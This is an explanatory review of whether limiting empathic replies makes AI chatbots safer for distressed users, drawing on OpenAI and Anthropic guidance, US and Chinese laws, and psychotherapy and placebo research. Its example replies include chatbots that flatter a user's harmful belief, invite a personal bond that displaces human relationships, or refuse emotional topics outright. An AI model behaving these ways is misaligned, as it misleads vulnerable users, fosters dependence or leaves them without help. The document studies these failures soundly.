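# Does restricting empathic responses make AI chatbots safer for distressed users?

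## What it means to restrict empathy in a chatbot

AI chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next words. People use them to write code and plan holidays, and also to talk about grief, loneliness, panic and suicidal thoughts. Companion chatbots, a separate class of product, play a friend or partner and continue the relationship from one conversation to the next.

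Since 2025, developers and lawmakers have begun to limit how warmly chatbots respond to people in distress. They worry that users will come to depend on a chatbot or mistake it for someone who cares about them, and that a chatbot trained to please will agree with something dangerous. In psychotherapy research, however, clients tend to do better when their therapist shows empathy and when the two have a strong therapeutic alliance, meaning their bond and their agreement on goals and tasks.

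That finding about human therapists does not automatically apply to software, partly because "restricting empathy" can mean very different things. One developer might stop a chatbot from telling users that it loves them, while another might make it end the conversation whenever someone mentions sadness. A distressed user is also anyone in emotional difficulty, from ordinary sadness to a suicidal crisis or psychosis, and a reply that helps someone at one end of that range may harm someone at the other.

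### One message and five replies

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot that her sister hasn't answered her messages for three weeks and so must hate her. She says that she can't sleep, that she cries at work, and that tonight she is going to tell her sister their relationship is over. Her message contains a feeling, a belief and a plan, but no sign of suicidal thinking. A chatbot could answer in at least five ways.

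| Type of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | "That breaks my heart. I've been thinking about you all day. I would never go silent on you the way she did, and you'll always have me." |
| Warm | "Three weeks of silence from your sister sounds really painful, and it makes sense that you can't sleep. I can't tell from here why she hasn't answered. Do you want to go over what you'd like to happen between you before you send anything tonight?" |
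| Practical | "People miss messages for many reasons. Wait until tomorrow before you write to her. For sleep, keep a fixed bedtime and avoid caffeine after noon." |
| Helpline template | "If you are struggling, support is available. Please contact a mental health professional, or call or text 988." |
| Refusal | "I'm not able to discuss personal or emotional matters. Can I help with something else?" |

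Empathy means understanding what another person is experiencing or trying to express, and conveying that understanding. Psychologists often divide it into understanding what someone feels, sharing some of the feeling, and being concerned for the person. We can observe only a chatbot's text, so for a chatbot the word covers only expressed behaviour. The warm reply expresses understanding (the silence hurts) and concern (the offer to think before sending), but doesn't claim to share the pain. The relationship-seeking reply is almost all shared feeling and shows little understanding, since it doesn't address the sleeplessness or the question of what the user wants from her sister.

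An empathic reflection is all or part of a reply intended to show understanding, such as "that sounds really painful." A chatbot can produce a clumsy or mistaken reflection as easily as a good one.

Warmth is the degree to which a reply leads the user to infer good intent, friendliness and trustworthiness. It often comes with empathy but doesn't have to. "Hang in there, you've got this!" is warm but shows no understanding of the problem, while a dry, exact restatement of the user's fear could show a good deal of understanding and little warmth.

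Validation is telling someone that a feeling makes sense, which is different from agreeing with the belief or plan attached to it. The warm reply validates the sleeplessness but leaves open whether the sister hates the user. Sycophancy is affirming what the user believes or wants even though it is wrong or harmful. The relationship-seeking reply is sycophantic in using the phrase "the way she did", which treats the sister's rejection as an established fact. A cold chatbot can be just as sycophantic, for example by replying, "Three weeks without contact indicates hostility. Ending the relationship is reasonable."

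The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, drew the same line for much more serious cases. The model was to "affirm a user's emotional experience, without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief". In one example, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply acknowledges how strong the link seems to the user, then asks about times when the newscasters did not mention what the user was thinking. The rejected reply agrees that the match is uncanny. Both replies are friendly, so a rule about tone would not distinguish them.

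A chatbot is relationship-seeking when it invites a personal bond by claiming to have feelings, disclosing things about itself or seeming personally invested in the user. In an example from OpenAI, a user is thinking of giving up on all their friends. The reply OpenAI rejected agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". An evaluator can identify relationship-seeking by reading the chatbot's replies.

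Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human feelings, intentions or consciousness to a system. It happens in the user, so an observer cannot identify it from the chatbot's reply alone. A user may anthropomorphise even the most businesslike chatbot, for instance by apologising for taking up its time. Emotional dependence is continued reliance on the chatbot for emotional needs in a way that harms the user's wellbeing, damages other relationships or displaces other help. An observer could only establish it by following someone for weeks or months.

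These distinctions matter when writing a rule. Deleting "that breaks my heart" from the relationship-seeking reply removes the claim of feeling but leaves the sycophancy. If the developer instead cools the tone of every reply, the warm reply loses its reflection of the user's pain, even though it had none of the features that prompted the worry.

### Forms of restriction, from mild to severe

A restriction is any rule or training that reduces or removes empathic behaviour. The mildest form forbids a chatbot from claiming to have feelings. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the model "should not pretend to be human or have feelings", but should still answer pleasantries naturally. OpenAI's examples show that it expected the rule to reduce empathy very little. When a user feels a bit sad and asks how the chatbot is doing, OpenAI rejects a joke about cosmic rays getting the chatbot down. It also rejects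 a flat statement that a language model has no feelings, which it labels "Not natural or empathetic". In the approved reply, the chatbot says it is "chugging along as always", says it is sorry the user feels down, and offers to talk or provide a distraction.

The rule's limits are unclear, however. OpenAI also approved "it means a lot" as an answer to a compliment, and allowed the model to tell a user that it "is rooting for you". A strict reader could interpret both as claims of feeling.

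Another restriction is to remind users that the system is a machine. In New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California also requires a reminder every three hours, but Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* describes it as a duty towards users the operator knows to be minors. An operator can show the reminder as a separate notice without changing the chatbot's replies, but it could still appear at a bad moment, such as just after someone has disclosed something painful.

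A cooler tone goes further, because it alters every reply. OpenAI's 2025 guidance told the model to sound by default like a colleague "rather than a close personal friend", without assuming familiarity. Under the heading "Be warm", the same guidance called for "frank, genuine friendliness" and warned against therapy speak. OpenAI also limited how cool the model could be. In one example, a user is still grieving a year after a father's death and feels that friends are tired of hearing about it. OpenAI rejects a brisk reply saying that friends aren't therapists and that the user can dwell on it or move on, because that reply "Ignores the user's emotional state".

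Redirection to people is harder to place on the scale because a referral can either accompany the conversation or replace it. New York's statute, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), bars anyone from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. When the protocol detects either, the user must receive a notification referring them to a crisis service such as the 988 line. An operator can meet that duty with the bare helpline template or with a referral inside a longer, kinder reply.

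In one OpenAI example, a user says they might kill themselves, and two possible replies both refer the user to a crisis hotline. OpenAI approves the reply that first acknowledges the pain of feeling that one has let people down. It marks as a violation the reply that opens with "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and moves directly to the hotline.

Ending or refusing a conversation removes empathy altogether. The clearest rule against this is OpenAI's 2025 statement that, in mental-health discussions, the model "should never change or quit the conversation". Its example of a rejected response begins "I don't feel comfortable talking about this". By that standard, the refusal in the table is unsafe as well as impolite.

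### What companies and governments have written

OpenAI gave each rule in the 2025 edition a level of authority, and it ranked some safety rules above those on empathy and warmth. "Root" rules applied regardless of what a developer or user asked for. They included bans on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania, and on any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones. The instruction to be supportive and empathetic in mental-health discussions was a "user" rule, which an explicit request could switch off. "Be warm" was a "guideline", which context alone could override.

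Outside acute danger, the limits on intimacy were firm, while empathy was a default. The rule against pretending to have feelings was also only a user-level default. A company that built a companion character on OpenAI's models could override that rule with an explicit instruction, but not the rule protecting the user's other relationships.

OpenAI replaced this text on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. This is broader than empathy, and a model could do much of it in a neutral voice.

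Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new edition also drops most of the style rules. In the 2025 edition, the style rules included the instruction to be warm. The practical effect may be small. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions change by change in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

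OpenAI has made its guidance on teenagers more detailed. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it describes in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). In August 2026 it clarified what counts as an appropriate "relational interaction" with a teenager, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

All of these documents describe intended behaviour. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target, usually written zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that the models in use do not fully match it. Measurements of ChatGPT's replies are therefore needed to show how it treats distressed users.

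Anthropic took a different approach with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and is used in training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the earlier constitution was basically a list of separate principles, whereas the new one explains the reasons for behaviour and keeps rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions.

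Anthropic, one of the largest developers, gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rigid rule that can backfire. This kind of automatic redirection is probably the most common form of restriction. Anthropic objects to referrals that ignore the person's situation, like the helpline template sent to someone who is upset with her sister, not to all referrals.

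Lawmakers have mostly regulated things other than the wording of replies. One example is California's SB 243, which the governor approved on October 13, 2025 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The law applies to systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and by sustaining a relationship over several interactions (Skadden, *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). It excludes bots used solely for customer service or business operations.

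Despite that definition, the law's main duties do not limit anthropomorphic behaviour. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, operators must maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services. They must measure suicidal ideation using evidence-based methods, which the law does not define. When they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI and take measures against sexually explicit material.

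Neither these duties nor New York's notices and crisis protocol would stop a companion chatbot from sending an adult the relationship-seeking reply about her sister. A second California law, AB 489, forbids developers and deployers from falsely implying that a licensed health professional is behind the output, but it does not limit how empathic a chatbot can be.

Illinois restricts the role AI can play in therapy. A state law signed by Governor JB Pritzker in August 2025 prohibits anyone from using AI to provide mental health and therapeutic decision-making, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from IDFPR, the state's professional regulator. The stated purpose of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, is to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals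 deliver therapy.

Licensed therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and organising referrals. Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy* describes a clear distinction between these tasks and therapeutic interaction. AI may not hold an empathic conversation with a therapy client, however carefully the developer has designed it. The distinction is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Friends as well as therapists might comfort someone about her sister, and it isn't obvious when a long run of such conversations becomes therapy.

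China's rules come closest to regulating emotional interaction itself. In late December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's impact would depend on whether its definition covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. Five government bodies issued the final measures on April 10, 2026, effective July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion* lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks the authorities identified.

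China's measures cover systems that simulate human personality and communication in "continuous emotional interactions with users" (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). Providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses. American legislators have concentrated on disclosure, crisis referral and professional licensing. The Chinese authorities treat the emotional bond itself as a source of harm, which gives providers a reason to make replies less intimate even where the measures do not specify the wording.

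### Four meanings of "safer"

People who argue about whether these restrictions make chatbots safer often mean different outcomes. One is fewer acute harms (suicides, self-harm, and psychotic or manic episodes that a conversation triggers or worsens). These events are rare but severe, and the crisis protocols in New York and California are meant to address them.

Another meaning of "safer" is less emotional dependence, which builds up slowly and may affect many more people. OpenAI tests for it separately from its other mental-health measures (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). "Safer" can also mean better mental health, such as lower scores on a depression questionnaire some weeks later. And it can mean more contact with human help, which counts only if the user rings the helpline, sees a doctor or tells a friend.

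A restriction can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the sister, the user is unlikely to become dependent on it, but she may also send the message and go to bed without help from anyone. The relationship-seeking reply might make her feel better tonight but keep her from phoning a friend tomorrow. The helpline template gives her a number to call but doesn't ensure that she reaches anyone, and an operator in New York complies by sending the referral whether or not anybody dials. So a claim that restriction makes chatbots safer needs to specify the outcome and the user's level of distress, because the same reply poses different risks to a user in suicidal crisis and a user whose sister has gone silent.

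In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different conditions, such as a warmer and a cooler version of the same chatbot. This tends to even out other differences between the groups, so if their outcomes later differ by more than chance would explain, the version of the chatbot is probably the cause. Without random assignment, it is uncertain what caused what. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out.

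A correlation, written r, describes how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%. Outcomes like depression have many causes, so a single factor seldom accounts for much more than that.

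The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. With a d of 0.2, that share falls to about 58%, and the groups overlap almost completely.

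The number needed to harm is often the most useful figure for describing harms. It is the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to show the harmful outcome, and it equals one divided by the difference in risk. Suppose that over a year 20 of every 1,000 users of a cool chatbot become emotionally dependent, compared with 25 of every 1,000 users of a warm one. The difference is 5 in 1,000, so the number needed to harm is 200. The added risk to any one user is small, but if ten million people used the warm chatbot instead of the cool one, 50,000 more of them would become dependent.

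The same calculation can be applied to benefits. If the warm version also relieved depression in one additional user out of every 50, then among 200 users, its warmth would on average relieve depression in four and cause dependence in one.

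## Psychotherapy research on empathy, alliance and outcome

The belief that an empathic reply helps a distressed person comes mostly from research on human therapists. In the 1950s the American psychologist Carl Rogers described empathy as sensing a client's private world as if it were one's own, without ever losing the "as if". Other researchers doubted that empathy helped every client. According to Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), empathy came under intense scrutiny in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and few new studies appeared until the mid-1990s. Researchers have since published enough studies for meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one average.

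### How closely empathy and alliance go with outcome

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 independent samples with 6,138 clients. The average correlation between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome was 0.28, equivalent to a d of 0.58, with a 95% interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.23 to 0.33. The link generally held across schools of therapy and kinds of problem, though its size varied considerably between studies. The team's 2011 analysis of 59 samples found a similar average correlation of 0.31.

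Some of the studies asked clients, therapists or outside observers how empathic the therapist seemed. Others tested empathic accuracy, meaning how correctly the therapist could judge what the client was feeling. Ratings from all three groups predicted outcome better than the accuracy tests did.

Perhaps feeling understood helps people more than being understood correctly. If so, a chatbot's expressed empathy might be enough to help, regardless of what produces it. But clients' ratings may also reflect general goodwill, since clients who are recovering tend to view everything the therapist does favorably. Observers' ratings are less vulnerable to this problem because the observers aren't the ones recovering, but they can still see when a session is going well, and this may influence their ratings.

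Research on the therapeutic alliance has found almost the same correlation across many more studies. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies of face-to-face therapy with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Only 2% of the studies had a negative correlation. *Psychotherapy Works*, a later overview of the field, still uses this estimate.

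Alliance questionnaires include statements such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on". If the helper were a chatbot, a user who endorsed the first statement would hold the belief that developers try to prevent when they limit relationship-seeking, but a user could endorse the second while regarding the chatbot as a machine.

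A good alliance doesn't require the therapist to agree with the client. In a session that Flückiger and colleagues reproduce, an anxious client dismisses a thought diary as "damned silly stuff" but offers to keep it anyway, because the therapist is the expert. The therapist says that they need a common understanding and asks whether the diary or the thoughts in it are silly, whereas a sycophantic helper would have agreed that the diary was silly and dropped it. The client turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at the past might reveal.

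The 2018 analysis also covered 23 samples, with 1,178 clients treated by internet, email, video or phone. The correlation was 0.275, almost the same as in face-to-face therapy, so the link doesn't seem to depend on client and therapist being in the same room. It may still depend on a human helper. The studies date from 2006 to 2016, before large language models, and most tested internet courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour.

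Adding the correlations for empathy and alliance would be a mistake, because the two measures partly overlap. Nienhuis and colleagues (2016) combined 53 studies in *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* and found a correlation of 0.50 between alliance and perceived empathy, which means the two share about a quarter of their variation. The correlation between alliance and the therapist's perceived genuineness was 0.59. The researchers warned that these qualities may not be distinct when the same person rates them all.

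Clients' belief in their therapist's credibility also predicts outcome, with a correlation of 0.35 across 10 samples in *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes*. Clients who think well of a therapist probably rate all of these qualities highly, so the 0.28 correlation for empathy is unlikely to reflect empathic wording alone.

### What a correlation of 0.28 means for clients

A correlation of 0.28 means that differences in empathy go along with about 8% of the variation in outcome. The association looks larger as a count of people. If 200 clients were split evenly between more and less empathic therapists, 100 of the clients might improve overall. A correlation of 0.28 between being in the more empathic group and improving would then mean that 64 clients improved in that group and 36 in the less empathic group, a gap of 28 percentage points.

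That calculation overstates the gap somewhat, because most researchers measure empathy and improvement on scales with many points. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and are split at their midpoints, the share of the high-empathy group with above-average outcomes is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. When r is 0.28, that share is 59%, compared with 41% in the low-empathy group. In either calculation, the gap would be the effect of empathy only if the two groups of clients were otherwise alike.

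The alliance results also varied widely around the average. Flückiger and colleagues estimated that about 71% of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The correlation was 0.26 for people with depression and 0.31 for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, but only 0.14 for people with substance use disorders and 0.15 for people with eating disorders.

The strength of the link between alliance and outcome also depended on which outcome researchers measured. Alliance correlated at 0.28 with scores on a widely used depression questionnaire, 0.18 with staying in treatment and 0.17 with measures of risky behaviour. Nearly all the data on the last two came from studies of substance use, so the type of client may explain the lower figures. Of the four meanings of "safer", this research is mainly relevant to better mental health. Flückiger and colleagues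 do not name dependence on the therapist as an outcome category.

### Counting empathic reflections

A developer can write a rule that makes a chatbot use or avoid particular kinds of sentence, but not one that creates an alliance. The closest equivalent to such a sentence in therapy research is the empathic reflection, which Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) examined in a meta-analysis, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*.

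The review covered 43 samples, with 2,710 clients and at least 573 therapists. Much of the recent research was on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for changing, most often in treatment for substance misuse. In most studies, outside observers identified the therapists' reflections, and researchers then tested whether clients who received more of them did better. The review included reflections regardless of how well the therapists delivered them.

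Overall, they did not. The average correlation was about 0.02, equivalent to a d of 0.04, and the results were similar at every timescale:

| What researchers compared with reflections | Clients | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| What the client said next | 743 | −0.01 |
| The client's rating of that moment when reviewing a recording | 144 | 0.04 |
| How productively the client worked, usually over the whole session | 409 | 0.14 |
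| Ratings after the session | 72 | 0.01 |
| Outcome at the end of therapy | 1,734 | 0.03 |

The one figure that stands out, 0.14, has an interval from −0.08 to 0.35, so it is compatible with no link. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a client who is working hard gives the therapist more to reflect.

Reflections in which the therapist guesses at something the client has only implied did no better than simple restatements. The average correlation was 0.15 for summaries that drew together several things the client had said, and 0.12 for reflections of the client's wish to change. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

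When a study reported only that an effect was not significant, the researchers entered it as zero, which pulls the average down and could have contributed to the null result. But they also found that less precise studies tended to give more favourable results, a common sign that small studies with unfavourable results have gone unpublished. They concluded that 0.02 might be too optimistic.

A more serious objection is that good therapists adapt to their clients. If a therapist offers more reflections to someone who is stuck, many of the hardest cases will be among the clients who receive the most, and the average could hide a real benefit. Studies of what clients say immediately after a reflection partly address this objection because they don't rely on comparing easy clients with difficult ones, and they found no benefit either. But therapists also choose when to reflect within a session,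 and they may do it at the most difficult moments.

The analysis doesn't support removing empathy altogether. The therapists in these studies all talked with their clients about the clients' problems. Researchers compared more reflections with fewer, or a reflection with some other response. They did not compare therapists who tried to understand their clients with therapists who were told not to.

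Elliott and colleagues attributed the gap between 0.28 for empathy and 0.02 for reflections to the difference between quality and quantity. A therapist who says "you sound sad" every two minutes would make many reflections, but the client might not feel understood. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because they found no quantitative research on how skilfully therapists delivered their reflections. They accused their field of "premature quantification", meaning that researchers had counted reflections before working out what makes one succeed.

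### The three steps of an empathic exchange

Clues about what makes a reflection succeed come from conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe talk in fine detail, including pauses, overlaps and gestures. A review found 21 such studies of psychotherapy, covering roughly 1,150 segments. The studies describe empathy as a three-step sequence. The client describes something distressing and shows how they feel about it, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or corrects that understanding.

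Two exchanges with a client called Paula show the difference the last step makes. Near the end of her therapy, Paula says she has begun to stand up for herself. She worries about going too far, then adds that it is coming along all right. The therapist replies that Paula is finding a healthy balance between taking control and being too aggressive. The reply stays close to what Paula has said and includes both her worry and her progress. Paula agrees emphatically while the therapist is still talking.

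In an earlier session, the therapist had guessed at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula said nothing at first, then sighed deeply. After another 8.8 seconds she said "no" and gave her own explanation. Elliott and colleagues think that a therapist trained in conversation analysis would probably have recognised the sigh and the silence as disagreement. A researcher counting reflections would have recorded one in each exchange.

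They therefore advise therapists to offer a reflection when a client expresses emotion while describing a problem, and to match the intensity of the feeling. The further a reflection goes beyond what the client has said, the more tentative it should be. Therapists should treat lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have missed something, and correct themselves.

Conversation analysts judge a reflection partly by whether the client agrees with it, but agreement is an imperfect guide. The woman whose sister hasn't answered her messages might well agree warmly with a reply that treats the rejection as a fact, and the exchange would look like a success even though the chatbot had been sycophantic. The analysts also consider whether the client makes progress on the work of therapy, which helps with this problem, but a chatbot that learned only from users' immediate approval would lack that check.

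The three steps suggest that a rule about wording alone would achieve little. If the results for human therapists carry over to chatbots, deleting "sounds really painful" from the warm reply would probably make little difference to this woman, and adding it to the top of the practical reply would probably do little good.

A rule would matter more if it stopped the chatbot from responding to her correction. She might write back that she is more angry than hurt, or that she is frightened because her sister has been ill. The warm reply invites such a correction by asking what she would like to happen, and a good second reply would adjust to what she said. The helpline template and the refusal don't express any understanding of her situation that she could correct.

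A chatbot working in text also gets less information than a therapist. It would have seen Paula's "no" but missed her sigh, so it has more reason to ask whether it has understood.

### Does the relationship cause the improvement?

The evidence so far shows that clients who have better relationships with their therapists improve more, but the improvement could come first. Someone whose depression lifts in the second week may credit the therapist and rate the relationship highly in the third.

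The timing of the ratings gives this suspicion some support. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 with outcome when clients or others rated the alliance near the end of therapy, compared with 0.22 for ratings from the first five sessions. Measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly anyway. The early ratings still predicted the outcome, but some clients begin to improve within those five sessions.

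To separate the two directions, Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, followed patients session by session. They obtained 17 datasets with 5,350 participants from nine countries and ran the same analysis on each, using the first seven sessions. Patients usually rated their symptoms before a session and the alliance after it. The model for predicting symptoms was:

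next symptoms = β₀ + β₁ × (alliance now) + β₂ × (symptoms now) + error

Each score is the difference from the patient's own average, in units of that patient's standard deviation. β₁ therefore shows whether a better-than-usual alliance comes before lower-than-usual symptoms in the same patient, after allowing for how bad the symptoms already were.

The estimate of β₁ was −0.065 (interval −0.092 to −0.038). When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above their usual level, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower. This effect is small, but it could build up over many sessions. In the other direction, when a patient's symptoms were one standard deviation higher than usual before a session, their alliance rating after it was 0.148 standard deviations lower.

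The suspicion that improvement comes first is therefore partly right, because symptoms do predict the alliance. However, the results don't show that this direction is more than twice as strong, because the intervals between ratings differed. Patients rated the alliance about 50 minutes after rating their symptoms, but didn't report symptoms again until about a week later. Patients also supplied both ratings, so a change in general mood could affect both.

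Alliance was less strongly linked to later symptoms in patients with more severe symptoms. The coefficient for this difference was 0.027, so the link would be roughly two-fifths weaker for a patient one standard deviation above average severity than for the average patient. This is a reason not to assume that a good relationship with a helper benefits the most distressed people most.

Clients' characteristics may also explain both the alliance and the recovery. People who trust easily and have supportive families may get on well with any therapist and also recover faster. The 2018 meta-analysis included 66 studies that reported results with and without statistical adjustment for characteristics at intake and similar factors. In these studies, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.25 before adjustment and 0.22 after. In *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for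 Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020) examined 60 samples with 6,061 participants. The correlations stayed between 0.23 and 0.31, with or without adjustment for intake characteristics and for other aspects of treatment, such as the therapist's competence.

Researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and they are unlikely to have measured everything that makes a person easy to help. The session-by-session analysis handles this better because it compares patients with themselves, so a stable trait such as trustfulness can't produce the result. A temporary influence still could, such as a good week at work that improves both the patient's mood and their view of the therapist.

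Clients rating both the relationship and their own recovery does not entirely explain the link between alliance and outcome either. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.25 when clients rated the alliance and 0.22 when observers did. It was 0.23 when the outcome came from sources such as dropout records, days of sobriety or hospital readmission.

Differences between therapists are further evidence that patients' personalities don't fully explain the link between alliance and outcome. If they did, it wouldn't matter which therapist a patient saw. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) analysed 152 studies using the number of patients per therapist. When a few therapists each see many patients, most of the differences in alliance come from the patients, but more can come from the therapists when a study includes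 many of them. The number of patients per therapist predicted the size of the alliance–outcome correlation, even after controlling for who rated the alliance and for study design.

According to *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists whose alliances are better on average also treat their patients somewhat more successfully. These therapists may have other strengths, such as choosing better treatments or noticing earlier when one is failing. Most of this causal research concerns the alliance as a whole, so it supports a role for empathy only indirectly, through the overlap between the two.

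Flückiger and colleagues conclude that the alliance is a moderate cause of good outcomes, in the sense of "cause" used in longitudinal research, but they accept that this is not experimental proof. They consider such an experiment impossible because assigning patients to a bad alliance would be unethical and because two people develop an alliance together. Researchers have, however, randomly assigned patients to warmer and cooler practitioners.

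### Experiments that assigned warmth at random

The best-known example comes from outside psychotherapy. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome to one of three groups. One group stayed on a waiting list. The other two received sham acupuncture twice a week, with needles that retracted instead of piercing the skin.

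In the "limited" group, the first visit lasted less than five minutes. The acupuncturist said this was a scientific study and that they had instructions not to converse with patients. In the "augmented" group, the first visit lasted 45 minutes. The acupuncturist asked about the patient's symptoms, way of life and understanding of the illness, listened actively, expressed empathy and spoke confidently about the treatment. The researchers trained four acupuncturists to provide both styles, and the patients didn't know that the relationship was being varied.

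After three weeks, 28% of the waiting-list group reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of the limited group and 62% of the augmented group. The two sham treatments differed by 18 percentage points, so the augmented style brought relief to about one additional patient in every six. On a 500-point scale of symptom severity, scores improved by 30 points in the waiting-list group, 42 in the limited group and 82 in the augmented group.

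This is good evidence that the way a practitioner treats a patient can change how the patient feels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because no group had a 45-minute conversation with a polite but neutral acupuncturist. The augmented group also received far more time, a detailed conversation about their illness and an assurance that the treatment was valuable, and any of these might have produced the benefit.

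The comparison group was also unusually cold. Its practitioners told patients that conversation was forbidden, which is more like a chatbot refusing to discuss emotional matters than one giving practical advice. Part of the 18-point gap may therefore come from the refusal to talk, which would be evidence against the most severe restrictions on chatbots but not against a slightly cooler tone. Relief from bowel symptoms over three weeks is also quite different from recovery from depression, and even more so from safety in a suicidal crisis.

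*Healing in a Social Context* describes a follow-up analysis in which some of the acupuncturists, despite their training, achieved better results than others whichever type of acupuncture they gave. Like therapists, acupuncturists who follow a script for warm behaviour evidently still differ in skill.

Other experiments had broadly similar results but also tested several factors at once. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* mentions one in which extra time and support improved outcomes for people with chronic low back pain. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* describes a simulated-therapy experiment in which the therapist's warmth and competence strengthened the alliance and raised expectations of success.

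An emotional style of conversation doesn't necessarily make clients feel better understood. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* compares emotion-focused conversations with solution-focused ones. Therapists rated their own empathy higher in the emotion-focused conversations, at 58.4 against 56.3 on one scale. Their clients' average empathy ratings were almost the same for both (58.4 and 58.2), as were their ratings of the bond (4.44 and 4.45). So a rule that steers a chatbot towards practical help need not make users feel less understood, provided that the chatbot still responds to what they tell it. However, these were role-plays with human therapists, who can show attention in many ways besides the choice of topic.

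*Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* (Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing warmth by itself. In three experiments, 421 healthy volunteers, mostly students, watched a silent video of moving green shapes or colours. Some heard an invented psychological explanation of why watching it would help them, while others were told only that they were in a control group. The experimenter behaved either neutrally or in a trustworthy, friendly and empathetic way.

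The third experiment, with 258 participants, tested a warm or neutral experimenter with or without the explanation. A week after the second viewing, perceived stress had fallen by 0.40 standard deviations among people who had both a warm experimenter and the explanation. Without the explanation, stress did not change with either a warm experimenter (d = −0.01) or a neutral one. Among people who had a neutral experimenter and the explanation, stress rose by 0.23 standard deviations, but this change was not significantly different from that in the two groups without the explanation.

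The benefit was inconsistent over time. At the first follow-up, a few days after the first viewing, the warm group's advantage was at its largest in the second experiment, but the groups did not differ significantly in the third. The volunteers weren't in distress, and the experimenters were psychology students following a script. Still, the pattern fits the idea that an alliance takes more than a bond, because friendliness had no measurable effect unless participants also had a reason to think the activity would help.

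The explanation was false, and it worked only when a warm person gave it. If warmth also makes a chatbot's explanations more effective, it would help a distressed user when the chatbot's explanation of her problem is sound, but could do her more harm when the explanation is wrong.

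## Mental-health chatbots: measured alliance and treatment trials

Flückiger and colleagues found nearly the same link between alliance and outcome in internet therapy as in face-to-face therapy, but the internet clients usually had a human therapist. Mental-health chatbots offer conversation and therapy exercises without a human therapist. Older chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa mostly selected from replies that staff had written in advance. Newer, generative chatbots use a large language model to write each reply.

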